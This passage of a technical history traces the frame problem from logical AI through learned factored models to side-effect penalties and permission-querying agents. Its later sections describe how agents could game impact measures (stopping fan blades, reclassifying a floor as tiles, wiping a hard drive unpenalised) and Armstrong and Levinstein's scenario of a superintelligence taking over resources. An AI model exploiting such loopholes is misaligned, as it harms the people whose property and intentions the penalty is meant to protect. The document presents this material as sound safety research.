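McDermott replied that most AI programs already follow some form of the "sleeping dog" strategy and leave the rest of the database alone. Such a program never considers the colour of the walls, so it avoids R1D1's paralysis. It can still repeat R1's mistake, because it also leaves the entry for the bomb's location alone. McDermott added that people, such as novice chess players, also overlook consequences even when they have all the information needed to derive them. Fodor answered that human fallibility is no guide to what to check and what to leave alone.

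The strategy also depends on which entries the program stores. When the fridge comes on, the program changes one entry if it stores plain bits, but in the fridge code it has to change all five, and leaving four alone would be an error. Sleeping dog programs work because their programmers chose entries that usually stay the same.

Lormand reports that McDermott and Patrick Hayes also protested that the philosophers' problems had nothing to do with the original frame problem. Lormand separates three of these problems. Dennett asked how to ignore what is obviously irrelevant, John Haugeland asked how to keep track of important side effects without constantly checking for them, and Fodor asked how to keep out "kooky" concepts such as fridgeon. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, quote Hayes as saying that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch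 of bananas".

The protest is fair about terminology. The 1969 problem was how to avoid writing out thousands of frame axioms, and a method can solve that for any vocabulary, sensible or not. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) wanted to keep "frame problem" for this narrow question and liked McDermott's name for the broad one, the "prediction problem". He considered the narrow problem essentially solved by nonmonotonic reasoning, a year before Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem.

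Fridgeons themselves are no trouble to represent, as Murray Shanahan pointed out. In the notation of the previous section, a single line can cover every particle:

$$\mathrm{Fridgeon}(x, do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{Particle}(x) \wedge \mathrm{FridgeOn}(do(a,s))$$

The planner updates one fact about the fridge and works out whether a particle is a fridgeon only if somebody asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the remaining difficulty metaphysical. Everyone agrees that the persistence assumption should apply to the fridge and not to fridgeons, but it is hard to say what principle justifies treating them differently.

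*The Frame Problem Today* (McCarthy, 1987), an unfinished draft, explains that the word "frame" comes from coordinate frames in geometry. When one coordinate changes, the others keep their values *relative to the frame*. An object that slides along the x-axis changes one coordinate, but if the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same slide changes two. *Frames in the space of situations* (1992) builds this into the logic by applying persistence only to variables in a chosen frame. It attributes the difficulty of indirect effects to the use of frames that are not independent of one another, which fits the example of the two switches and their light.

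McCarthy acknowledged the drawback that somebody has to classify every new variable as basic or not, and attach each basic one to a frame. Since 1960 he had wanted to build systems that could be told about a new variable and what changes it, and could combine this with the information they already had. He wrote that one can avoid the frame problem in various ways when the set of variables is fixed, and most practitioners in 1987 did not build systems that could learn about new ones.

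### What remains for an agent that learns its concepts

Fodor's argument is a weak objection to a hand-built planner, because no engineer would give a robot a variable for fridgeons, but it is a stronger one when an algorithm produces the variables. The persistence assumption and any count of changes then apply to whatever variables the algorithm produced.

Sperber and Wilson offer a reason why a learner might avoid kooky concepts. Once you have inferred that a particle is a fridgeon, you can infer nothing further from it, whereas learning that some food is refrigerated lets you infer that it will keep longer and taste different. They expect that a mind that weighs the benefit of an inference against the effort it takes will favour concepts with many consequences, which typically belong to a causal theory. This gives a learner a reason to avoid fridgeons but not the fridge code, because the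 y bits and f together determine where every particle is.

A preference for short effect lists does better. Suppose the available actions are to press the fridge switch and to move each particle separately. Listing all their effects takes five entries with plain bits, eight in the particle code and nine in the fridge code. Now suppose the switch is wired differently and also moves all four particles. The list then takes nine entries with plain bits and only five in the fridge code. The same preference therefore selects plain bits under the first wiring and the fridge code under the second.

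This limits what the argument from fridgeons and grue can establish. Gemes argues from grue that "nature is uniform" is incoherent as a claim purely about the world, and the five bits support a parallel conclusion about "most things stay unchanged". But whether *some* set of variables gives every action a short list of changes is partly a fact about the world. McCarthy imagined a world in which it is completely random which actions affect which variables, and in which this depends on the values of all the variables. In that world, showing that a long plan leaves one variable alone could require tracing every variable through every step, and he thought people would find it just as hard.

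A good variable can look unnatural beforehand. *Green emeralds grue diamonds* gives the example of energy, which looks like an arbitrary sum of terms for height, speed, temperature and composition but is among the most useful quantities in physics. The essay concludes that categories are natural or unnatural relative to the universe we live in.

A learning agent, however, sees only part of its universe. Suppose it has only pressed the fridge switch and shaken the box so that all four particles change sides together. For these two actions, the particle code needs two entries, the plain bits need five and the fridge code needs nine. An agent that prefers short lists would therefore learn the particle code, and would later count a nudge to particle 1 as four changes and another shake of the whole box as one. A penalty computed from these variables would weight the changes the same way, because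 the variables were chosen to fit the agent's past actions. More varied experience could correct this, but whether data can single out the right variables at all is a harder question. Later research took it up directly.

None of these codes makes a change in the particles disappear from the model. The change disappears only if the agent discards information, and the pressure towards economy that removes fridgeons can also remove things people care about. Whether a vase is intact has never made a difference to a robot that has only delivered boxes. Sperber and Wilson's test would favour a concept of breakage in an agent with a broad theory of household objects, in which broken vases leak and their pieces cut people. If the robot's only theory is about moving boxes across the room, the test gives it no more reason to keep track of the vase than to keep track of fridgeons.

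## 1989–2010: Factored models, and learning from data what an action affects

An agent with sensible variables still has to know which of them each action changes, and in the logical methods a person had to write this down. From 1989 onwards, researchers replaced lists of effects with probabilistic diagrams in which arrows represent influences. They then developed algorithms that learn the arrows from an agent's experience. Such an algorithm can add a missing influence, but it can also omit a real one when the effect is rare.

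### Arrows from one moment to the next

Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa described the *dynamic Bayesian network* in a 1989 paper on persistence and causation. Its diagram has two columns of nodes, with every variable at the present moment on the left and the same variables one step later, written with a prime, on the right. An arrow from X to Y′ means that the present value of X may influence the next value of Y. The variables with arrows into Y′ are its *parents*, and a table lists the probability of each value of Y′ for every combination of its parents' values.

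A factored MDP can have one such network for each action. Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, write the probability of the next state **x**′ as

$$P(\mathbf{x}' \mid \mathbf{x}, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_a(x_i' \mid \mathbf{u}_i)$$

where **u**ᵢ stands for the present values of variable i's parents under action a. This is the product from the first section, except that the arrows now show what influences each variable. Suppose the straight route through the room delivers the box with probability 0.9, leaves the vase intact with probability 0.6, and never affects the floor or the lamp. The probability of ending with a delivered box, a whole vase, a dry floor and a lit lamp is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.54.

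In *Planning Under Uncertainty*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks calculate how much space this saves. With M yes/no variables and at most L parents each, the tables need roughly M × 2^L numbers. For 30 variables with three parents each, that makes 240 numbers per action, while a full table of transitions between the 2³⁰ states has more than 10¹⁸ entries. The saving depends on leaving arrows out, because a network in which every variable had all 30 as parents would need about 32 billion numbers. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, describe the saving as often exponential.

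A modeller who leaves out the arrow from X to Y′ is claiming that, once you know the values of Y′'s parents, knowing X doesn't help predict Y's next value. Drawing the arrow commits the modeller to much less, because the table can still give the same probabilities for every value of X. An unnecessary arrow therefore makes the table longer without making the model false, as wrongly leaving one out would.

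The product also treats the next values of different variables as independent, given the present state and action. Suppose the vase is full of water, the straight route smashes it with probability 0.4, and the floor gets wet exactly when the vase smashes. The product gives a probability of 0.16 that both happen and 0.36 that neither does, but the true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. A modeller can fix this by merging the two variables into one or by adding an arrow between them in the right-hand column, though Kearns and Koller's formula has no such arrows.

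### Dropping something fragile

Boutilier and Goldszmidt (1996), in *The Frame Problem and Bayesian Network Action Representations*, examined the frame problem in these diagrams. Their example has four yes/no variables: *holding* (the robot holds a certain object), *fragile*, *broken* and *hasglue*. The effect axiom for the action *drop* covers one case, in which the robot holds the object and the object is fragile. After the drop, the object is broken and the robot no longer holds it.

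This axiom has two gaps. It doesn't imply that *hasglue*, which the action doesn't affect, keeps its old value. Boutilier and Goldszmidt call this the *persistence of unaffected fluents*. It also doesn't imply that *broken*, which the action affects only if the robot is holding a fragile object, keeps its old value otherwise. They call this the *persistence of affected fluents*.

Both gaps reappear in the network as table entries that somebody has to fill in. After a drop, *broken* has three parents, so its table has eight rows:

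| Broken before | Holding | Fragile | Probability of broken after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | effect of the drop |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | effect of the drop |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | persistence |
| no | yes | no | 0 | persistence |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | persistence |
| no | no | yes | 0 | persistence |
| yes | no | no | 1 | persistence |
| no | no | no | 0 | persistence |

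Six of the eight rows only record that the object stays as it was, and so do both rows in the table for *hasglue*. Boutilier and Goldszmidt define the frame problem for Bayesian networks as the need to write out such entries.

To save work, the user can enter only the arrows and probabilities that represent a change, and a program can fill in the rest as persistence. For *broken*, the user would enter two rows and the program six. But if the user forgets that dropping an object can break it, the program fills in the whole table as persistence, which falsely implies that dropping an object never breaks it. Omissions become false claims in the same way with Reiter's successor state axioms.

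### How large the tables get

In logic, Boutilier and Goldszmidt count

$$2\,|P|\,|A|$$

explicit frame axioms for |P| variables and |A| actions. Each pair of a variable and an action needs one axiom for "true stays true" and one for "false stays false". The earlier count of almost MN was lower because it used a single axiom per pair and skipped the pairs in which the action changes the variable. Under conditional effects those pairs need frame axioms too, for the cases in which the condition fails.

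They compare this with three other representations. An example with 100 variables and 20 actions shows the difference. Each action affects f = 10 variables, so an average variable responds to n = 2 actions. Each affected variable has k = 3 parents under a given action, as *broken* does, and m = 4 parents when all the actions share one table. Each effect has c = 2 conditions (such as *holding* and *fragile*) and needs e = 1 axiom.

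| Representation | Approximate size | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit frame axioms | $2\lvert P\rvert\lvert A\rvert$ | 4,000 axioms |
| A separate network for each action | $\lvert A\rvert\,(2(\lvert P\rvert - f) + f\,2^k)$ | 5,200 table rows |
| One network with the action as an extra parent | $\lvert A\rvert\lvert P\rvert\,2^m$ | 32,000 table rows |
| Reiter's axioms | $\lvert P\rvert\,n\,c\,e$ | 400 conditions |

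The ordinary tables are much larger than Reiter's axioms, though the comparison is rough because the units differ. The single network is the largest because a variable that matters under one action becomes a parent under all of them. For example, repairing an object requires glue, so *hasglue* becomes a parent of *broken*. This also doubles the rows for *drop*, even though glue is irrelevant to that action.

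Boutilier and Goldszmidt remove this difference in size by replacing each table with a decision graph. The graph for *broken* first branches on the action. *Drop* and *repair* have their own branches, and every other action follows an "else" branch that leaves *broken* as it was. When the conditions are conjunctive, the graph takes as much space as Reiter's axioms. Any harmful action the modeller overlooked also follows the "else" branch, so the model predicts that it leaves *broken* unchanged.

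### Learning the numbers when the arrows are known

Kearns and Koller let an agent learn the probabilities from experience but gave it the arrows between variables in advance. They thought this was reasonable in many cases because people often understand a domain's qualitative properties.

Their algorithm, DBN-E³, counts how often the agent has tried each action with each combination of parent values. If the lamp is not a parent of the vase, trips with the lamp on or off all count toward the same estimate of how often the vase breaks. The algorithm treats an estimate as known once its count is high enough. In a state where all the relevant estimates are known, it computes one plan for earning as much reward as possible using known estimates, and another for reaching an unknown one. Kearns and Koller prove that at least one of the plans is worth following. Because the algorithm pools experience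 in this way, the number of actions the agent needs grows polynomially with the number of table entries, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states.

They measure success by reward. In the proof, they discard every path that includes a transition with a very small table entry, because rewards are bounded and such paths contribute little to the average. They also count an estimate as accurate if it is within a fixed margin of the true probability, so an estimate of zero can count as accurate when the true probability is small. Neither step reduces the agent's reward much. But a vase that earns no reward can break on the discarded paths, and estimates accurate enough for deliveries may be too inaccurate to protect it.

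### Learning the arrows

Kearns and Koller left open how to learn the arrows, which they called the most intriguing of the remaining problems. Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin (2006), in *Chi-square Tests Driven Method for Learning the Structure of Factored MDPs*, proposed a general framework, SDYNA, in which an agent acts, updates a factored model and replans at every step. In their implementation, SPITI, each variable has a decision tree for each action. All the trees are empty at first, so the model starts with no arrows between variables.

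To decide whether the tree for Y′ should branch on X, SPITI compares how Y′ turned out when X was true with how it turned out when X was false. It computes a chi-square statistic, which is larger when the difference is less likely to be due to chance, and adds the branch only if the statistic exceeds a threshold. A branch on X in the tree for Y′ amounts to an arrow from X to Y′.

Raising the threshold produces fewer arrows. Degris and colleagues tested this on data from 4,000 random steps in a coffee-delivery problem with six variables and a factory problem with 17. High thresholds at least halved the size of the model and made the resulting policies only slightly worse. On a problem with heavy random noise, the model shrank from more than 9,000 nodes to fewer than 300, and the smaller models gave better policies. Degris and colleagues chose a threshold of 7.88, which would be exceeded by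 chance in about one of every 200 tests.

A threshold this strict is useful because it limits false arrows. The factory problem has 17 variables and 14 actions, so there are 17 × 17 × 14 = 4,046 possible arrows. If none were real and SPITI tested each once, it would still add about 20. Each unnecessary yes/no parent can double the number of cases to estimate, which leaves less data for each. However, Degris and colleagues chose the threshold by its effect on policies, and a policy can earn full reward even when the model is poor for variables the reward doesn't depend on.

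### One structure learner, step by step

SPITI came without a proof of how much experience it needs. Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007), in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, gave such a proof for a different algorithm, which learns the arrows during a single long run without resets. Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, reduced the experience required. They compare the task to moving to a town with k weather forecasters and working out which one to trust, when each gives a probability of rain and you see only whether it rained.

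Their algorithm, Met-Rmax, takes as input n yes/no variables and a number D, the most parents that any variable can have. For each variable and each action, it treats every set of D variables as a possible set of parents and gives each set its own forecaster. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Each forecaster predicts the variable's next value from its own set of parents. If it has too little data for the present combination of their values, it returns "don't know".
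2. If any remaining forecaster returns "don't know", so does the algorithm. It observes what happens and passes the result to the forecasters that lacked data.
3. If all the remaining forecasters agree to within a margin ε, the algorithm predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest forecast. It does not need to find out which set of parents is correct.
4. If they disagree by more than ε, the algorithm returns "don't know" and observes the result. For each pair of forecasters at least ε/2 apart, it adds to a running comparison of their squared errors.
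5. After m such comparisons between two forecasters, it eliminates the one with the larger total error.

A planner uses the predictions and assumes the best possible outcome wherever the prediction is "don't know", so the agent favors actions it has not tried enough.

Diuk and colleagues tested Met-Rmax on a ring of eight computers, each of which is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down. The agent can reboot one machine or do nothing, which makes nine actions. A machine's next condition depends on the current conditions of itself and its two neighbours, so D = 3. There are 56 ways to choose three machines out of eight, so there are 8 × 9 × 56 = 4,032 forecasters. Met-Rmax learned to keep the machines running much faster than Strehl and colleagues' algorithm did, though not as fast as an algorithm that was given the correct arrows at the start. On a stock-trading problem, the difference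 between Met-Rmax's results and those of the algorithm with the arrows was within the margin of error.

The agent's policy is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to be within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows with n^(D+3) and 1/ε³. The proof assumes that D is large enough and that one of the candidate sets of parents is right, which means that the next value of each given variable depends only on other given variables and the action. "Optimal" is defined by the reward.

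### An effect that occurs once in a hundred trips

Suppose the straight route breaks the vase with probability 0.01 per trip, and somebody replaces the vase each time. The probability that a robot sees no breakage in N trips is

$$(1 - 0.01)^N$$

which is about 0.37 for N = 100 and 0.05 for N = 300. A robot that makes 100 trips therefore has more than a one in three chance of collecting data in which the straight route is harmless. If it estimates probabilities by counting, it assigns a probability of zero to breaking the vase, and the model has a missing influence. At ten trips a day, the same robot would then break about 36 vases a year.

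An estimate of zero can change the robot's route. The straight route takes one minute and the round route takes three. Suppose β in the first section's cost formula is raised to 1,000 and the penalty uses the expected number of changed variables. With the true probability, the straight route costs 1 + 10 = 11 and the round route costs 3, so the robot goes round. With an estimate of zero, the straight route costs only 1, so the robot goes straight.

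Seeing a few breakages may not be enough either. Degris and colleagues mention a version of their method, which they did not test, with a single tree per variable in which the action is one more thing the tree can branch on. The tree for the vase then needs a chi-square value above 7.88 before it distinguishes the two routes. If the robot makes 300 trips by each route and breaks b vases, all on the straight one, the standard formula gives

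$$\chi^2 = \frac{600\,b}{600 - b}$$

Seven breakages give 7.08 and eight give 8.11, so passing the test takes at least eight. The expected number is three, and the probability of eight or more is about 0.01. Even after 800 trips by each route, the chance of passing is only slightly above one half.

Suppose the robot breaks three vases in those 300 straight trips. Without a branch for the route, the tree pools all 600 trips and assigns a breakage probability of 0.005 to both routes. The costs become 1 + 5 = 6 for the straight route and 3 + 5 = 8 for the other, so the robot goes straight. Its model has a variable for the vase and a probability that the vase will break, but omits the route's effect on that probability.

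Other methods express the preference for sparse graphs as a penalty on the size of the model. *Active Learning of Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2007) uses the BIC score, which combines a measure of how well a graph fits the data with a size penalty, and multiplies the penalty by an adjustable weight λ. The paper reports that changing λ can make the learned network more accurate. In the standard score, where λ = 1, each extra probability in the model increases the penalty by half the natural logarithm of the number of observations. For the 600 trips, it would take five breakages to justify the arrow from route to vase at λ = 1 and ten at λ = 2. With three breakages, the learned graph would omit the arrow at either setting.

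SPITI as tested avoids this error because it has a separate tree for each action, so three breakages in 300 straight trips give an estimated breakage probability of 0.01. But the threshold still determines which conditions the tree branches on. If the vase breaks only when the floor is wet, a tree that doesn't branch on the floor's wetness gives the same estimate for wet and dry days.

Diuk and colleagues' algorithm can miss the same effect because of its margin, ε. With ε = 0.02, it treats forecasts of 0 and 0.01 as agreeing, so it doesn't look for the better set of parents. A smaller ε helps only if the forecasters get enough data, and the number of comparisons that the proof requires grows with 1/ε². Their experiments with Met-Rmax used m = 7 for stock trading and m = 50 for the computers, where m is also the number of samples a forecaster needs before it makes a prediction. An effect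 with probability 0.01 has a 93% chance of not appearing in seven samples and a 61% chance of not appearing in 50. Once a forecaster can make a prediction for a combination of parent values, it stops receiving data for that combination, so it would keep its estimate of zero.

These settings were adequate for the rewards in those two problems. A designer who cared about vases could demand more samples or lower the threshold for that one variable, but would first have to know that the vase needed special treatment. Collecting more data would also mean breaking more vases, because the robot learns about breakages by causing them. It has to break at least eight vases to pass the chi-square test, and the optimistic planner in Met-Rmax sends it down the straight route because the outcome there is still unknown.

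### Arrows that the reward does not reveal

In *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs*, Chakraborty and Stone (2011) removed the need to know D in advance. Their algorithm, LSE-RMax, looks for the smallest set of parents that can't be improved by adding more. In the stock-trading problem, it found the correct parents for almost 85% of the variables within 1,000 steps and earned about as much as an algorithm that was given all the arrows.

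They also prove that LSE-RMax eventually finds all the parents if planning with a model that lacks a true parent of any variable always yields clearly less than the best possible reward over the agent's planning horizon. High reward then implies that the model has every arrow it needs. This condition is plausible in the stock-trading problem, where the missing arrows affect earnings.

The condition fails for the vase. Whether the vase breaks on the straight route may depend on where someone has put it, but an agent whose model lacks the arrow for that dependence delivers boxes just as quickly. High reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the model includes the arrow. Chakraborty and Stone add that their method can still work well when the condition does not strictly hold, provided near-optimal reward requires most of the "crucial" parent factors. In their setting, a factor is crucial if the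 reward depends on it. LSE-RMax might still learn the arrow from ordinary data about the vase, but this part of the proof would not guarantee it.

### The variables are still an input

All these algorithms choose arrows between variables that somebody has supplied. SPITI can branch only on the variables in its state description, and Met-Rmax can form parent sets only from the n variables it receives. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) later gave further guarantees for unknown arrows, again over given variables. Later work on latent variables and causal graphs took up the separate problem of learning the variables themselves.

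A robot experiment by Diuk and colleagues comes closest to having an agent choose its own variables. They divided a flat surface into two kinds of terrain, and an action that moved their LEGO robot left on one kind moved it right on the other. Each of the robot's four artificial sensors divided the surface differently, and only one matched the real terrain. An agent that used the forecaster method to choose among the sensors found the right one and learned to reach the goal, while an agent with only a wrong sensor learned a noisy model and never reached it.

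That failure was easy to notice because the terrain affected the robot's movement. If Met-Rmax were instead put in the room with the empty vase and given only the variables *box delivered*, *floor dry* and *lamp on*, all the assumptions of its guarantee could still hold, because the next value of each variable depends only on the current values of these three and the action. More data would not reveal damage to the vase, because the model has no variable for the vase that an arrow could point to.

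Suppose the vase is full of water, so the first straight trip also leaves a puddle. Somebody dries the floor but doesn't replace the vase, and the next 299 trips leave the floor dry. These data contain indirect evidence of the missing variable, because the floor got wet only while the vase was whole. But a learner without that variable records only that the floor got wet once in 300 trips, which is too little evidence to meet SPITI's threshold for connecting the wet floor with anything.

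## 2016–2018: Penalties and permissions written over listed features

Researchers judged the structure-learning algorithms by reward, so designers had no standard way to also protect objects such as vases. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues made avoiding such side effects a separate research problem. A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can subtract reward for it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

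"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued for a general remedy because side effects resemble one another across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture. The paper also argued that side effects would be harmful on average, since the present state of a room may already reflect what people want.

In a footnote they suggested a connection with the frame problem. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that the designer has to specify what should stay the same as well as what should change. The original frame problem concerned what *does* stay the same. A penalty on side effects has to address both what should stay the same and what does, because the agent has to predict a change before it can avoid it.

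### The general form of an impact penalty

Lindner and colleagues write most proposals in one form:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here R_spec is the reward the designer specified, b_t is the baseline state at time t, d measures how far the actual state s_t deviates from it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The box-carrying robot minimizes minutes + βk, which has this form, with the starting state as the baseline and the number of changed variables as the deviation.

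The starting state is a poor baseline when something other than the robot can change the environment. If somebody switches off the lamp while the robot is working, the robot is penalized for a change it did not cause and has a reason to switch the lamp back on. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. The lamp is off in both cases, so the robot receives no penalty for it. But passivity can also do damage, for instance when a robot stops halfway through carrying a heavy box or a self-driving car does nothing on a motorway.

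They also warned that such penalties may be very sensitive to how the state is represented. Their example was a spinning fan, which could count as constant or as constantly changing. If the state contains the variable *fan on*, nothing changes while the fan runs, and switching it off is one change. If it contains the angle of the blades instead, the state differs from the starting state at almost every moment. An agent with a starting-state baseline could then lower its penalty by stopping the blades where they began. A passive baseline removes that incentive, but a draught that slows the fan slightly would eventually put the blades far from their baseline angle, a difference nobody would mind.

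The choice of what to measure can also hide the harmful part of a change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of waste it releases, which counts a kilogram of toxic waste the same as a kilogram of oxygen. If one reaction releases a little toxic waste and another releases more oxygen, the penalty favours the toxic one. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value leaves the risk of poisoning in place.

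### Comparing worlds over billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with much larger side effects, such as a very powerful AI taking over the Earth's resources to make paperclips. They give the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where u is its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight. The baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it does not.

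Taken literally, any two such worlds differ, because every action eventually shifts particles everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe a world only by a long list of coarse variables, and treat two worlds with the same values as equivalent. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought a superintelligent AI would require millions if not billions of these. If v is one combination of values for the whole list V, a possible penalty is

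$$R = \max_{v} \big| P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X) \big|$$

The method works even if nobody cares about Io. The variables are meant to be so broad and varied that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them. They can't be tied too closely to whether the AI is running, so the AI's own electricity use is unsuitable, but the whole county's electricity use might work.

Suppose the list contains 20 independent variables that behave like fair coin flips, plus *vase intact*, which is certain to be true without the AI. An AI that takes control and fixes all 21 values makes one combination certain that previously had a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, so R, the largest difference in probability, is almost 1. An AI that only breaks the vase shifts the probability from combinations with a whole vase to combinations with a broken one. Each has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, so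 R is about one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein offer this maximum only as an example, and a penalty that added up all the differences would treat the broken vase as a large change. Still, their argument for including many variables is about sweeping changes, so it gives little reason to expect that adding an unrelated variable, such as air pressure in Dhaka, will protect one vase.

Because the AI estimates R itself, effects it cannot predict do not add to R. Armstrong and Levinstein intend this for cases such as a very close election in which a voter changes sides because the AI served apricots for breakfast. They think the result should not count as high impact because nobody could have foreseen it. They note that an AI's limits make the approach easier, because the two probabilities move closer together when the AI has difficulty predicting a variable. For the same reason, R is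 small for a harmful effect that the AI's model omits.

They ran no experiments. They also doubted that anyone could safely find μ by starting high and gradually lowering it, because the AI might do nothing for a million reductions and then, at the next one, skip the useful range and become dangerous.

### A whitelist of permitted changes

In June 2018 the researcher Alex Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, proposed in *Worrying about the Vase* a whitelist of changes an agent may make, with a penalty for all others. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and keeps a probability for what each one is. If it assigns probability 0.9 to an object being a vase, and after its action assigns 0.9 to the object being a heap of shards, then 0.8 of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards". The penalty is proportional to that amount, unless the whitelist contains the change from vase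 to shards.

The agent can learn the whitelist from examples of acceptable changes. Each entry permits a change in only one direction, so permission to turn shards into a vase doesn't allow the agent to turn a vase into shards. If the whitelist is incomplete, the agent may miss opportunities, which is safer than the damage it could do if a list of forbidden changes were incomplete.

TurnTrout tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds where the agent had to reach a goal square quickly and faced no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist finished every level without a side effect, as long as the simulated noise in its object recognition stayed reasonable.

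These worlds supplied the right objects and classes, which TurnTrout listed as an assumption. The agent's categories must cover the vast majority of harmful side effects, at least indirectly. For example, an agent may not recognise pollution but may recognise the things it damages. The categories must also stay the same. An agent forbidden to break a floor into tiles could come to classify the floor as a collection of tiles, and removing some would then no longer count as a change. In TurnTrout's clearest counterexample, the categories don't change. Moving a powerful magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the penalty is zero because the object is a hard drive before and after.

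One reader of the post pointed out that a penalty on immediate effects ignores vases that fall over after the agent has finished. A penalty on long-term effects could lead the agent to prevent all change, including changes that other people want. TurnTrout had already named this tendency "clinginess" and considered it a serious flaw in impact measures generally.

### Asking the user which features may change

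An agent that pays a penalty may still accept it in exchange for enough reward, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an upper limit on the value of the task. In 2018 Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, instead described an agent that never changes a feature without permission, but can ask for it. The agent plans in a factored MDP and sorts the features into three sets:

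- *free* features, which it knows it may change, such as its own location;
- *locked* features, which it knows it must not change;
- *unknown* features, about which the user has a view that the agent has not yet learned.

Until it hears otherwise, the agent treats unknown features as locked. Its best policy under that rule is the *safely optimal* one, which it can find by linear programming (maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints). Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by a factor γ. The program is

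$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\; & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\; & \sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a) + \delta(s',s_0) \;\text{ for every } s', \\
& x(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ if a locked or unknown feature has changed in } s
\end{aligned}
$$

where r is the reward, T gives the transition probabilities, and δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other. The first constraint makes the visits to each state match the arrivals. The second keeps the agent out of every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. It therefore forbids even opening a door and closing it again, although Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension in which the user can allow changes that the agent reverses by the end.

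Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, open the doors or move the boxes, which might contain something fragile. It has four sensible routes, listed here from best to worst:

| Route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet |
| Past box 1, pushing it aside | box 1, door 2 |
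| Past box 2, pushing it aside | box 2, door 2 |
| Around all the boxes | door 2 |

The building also has a third box and a third door, but the robot's best route would not change either of them whatever the user answered, so the robot never needs to ask about them. To find the features worth asking about, the DomPolicies algorithm first plans as if the robot were allowed to change every unknown feature, which gives the carpet route. It then forbids changing the carpet and plans again, which gives the route past box 1. It goes on to forbid other combinations of the features that the routes found so far would change, skipping any combination whose best route it already knows. In the example, four features are relevant, which makes 16 combinations, and the algorithm has to plan for only five of them.

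The user may have time for only one question, about at most k features. For a question q, let u(q, C) be the value of the robot's best safe policy after the answer, if C is the set of features that are really free. The maximum regret of q is the most the robot could lose by not having asked some other question of the same size:

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\, C} \big[\, u(q', C) - u(q, C) \,\big]$$

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. To put numbers on this, suppose that the user has already permitted opening door 2, and that the four routes take 2, 5, 6 and 9 minutes. The robot can now safely take the nine-minute route, and it may ask about one more feature:

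| Question about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | only box 1 is free | 9 − 5 = 4 minutes |
| Box 1 | only the carpet is free | 9 − 2 = 7 minutes |
| Box 2 | only the carpet is free | 9 − 2 = 7 minutes |

The agent asks about the carpet. If it could ask about two features, it would choose the carpet and box 1. Its maximum regret would then be 9 − 6 = 3 minutes, which would occur if only box 2 were free.

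Checking every possible question becomes slow as k grows, so Zhang and colleagues designed MMRQ-k, an algorithm that skips questions it can prove are no better than those it has already evaluated. They tested it in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, each an unknown feature. The robot preferred walking on carpets, but always had a carpet-free path along the edge. They scored each question from 0 (the smallest possible maximum regret) to 1 (no useful information for the robot). MMRQ-k found a best question in every case where they compared it with exhaustive search, and took less time. A faster greedy method often matched it for small k but did worse as k grew. The gap was widest with four features per question and ten relevant carpets. Random questions also did well once the robot could ask about nearly everything.

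The robot can't use this method if it has no safe route at the start. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) let it ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists. Suppose two routes share one unknown feature, which is free with probability 0.5, and each also needs a feature of its own that is free with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, while starting with a feature more likely to be free takes 2.24. In grids with 14 carpets, computing the best question exactly took about 41 seconds each time, and the paper's faster approximations needed almost as few questions.

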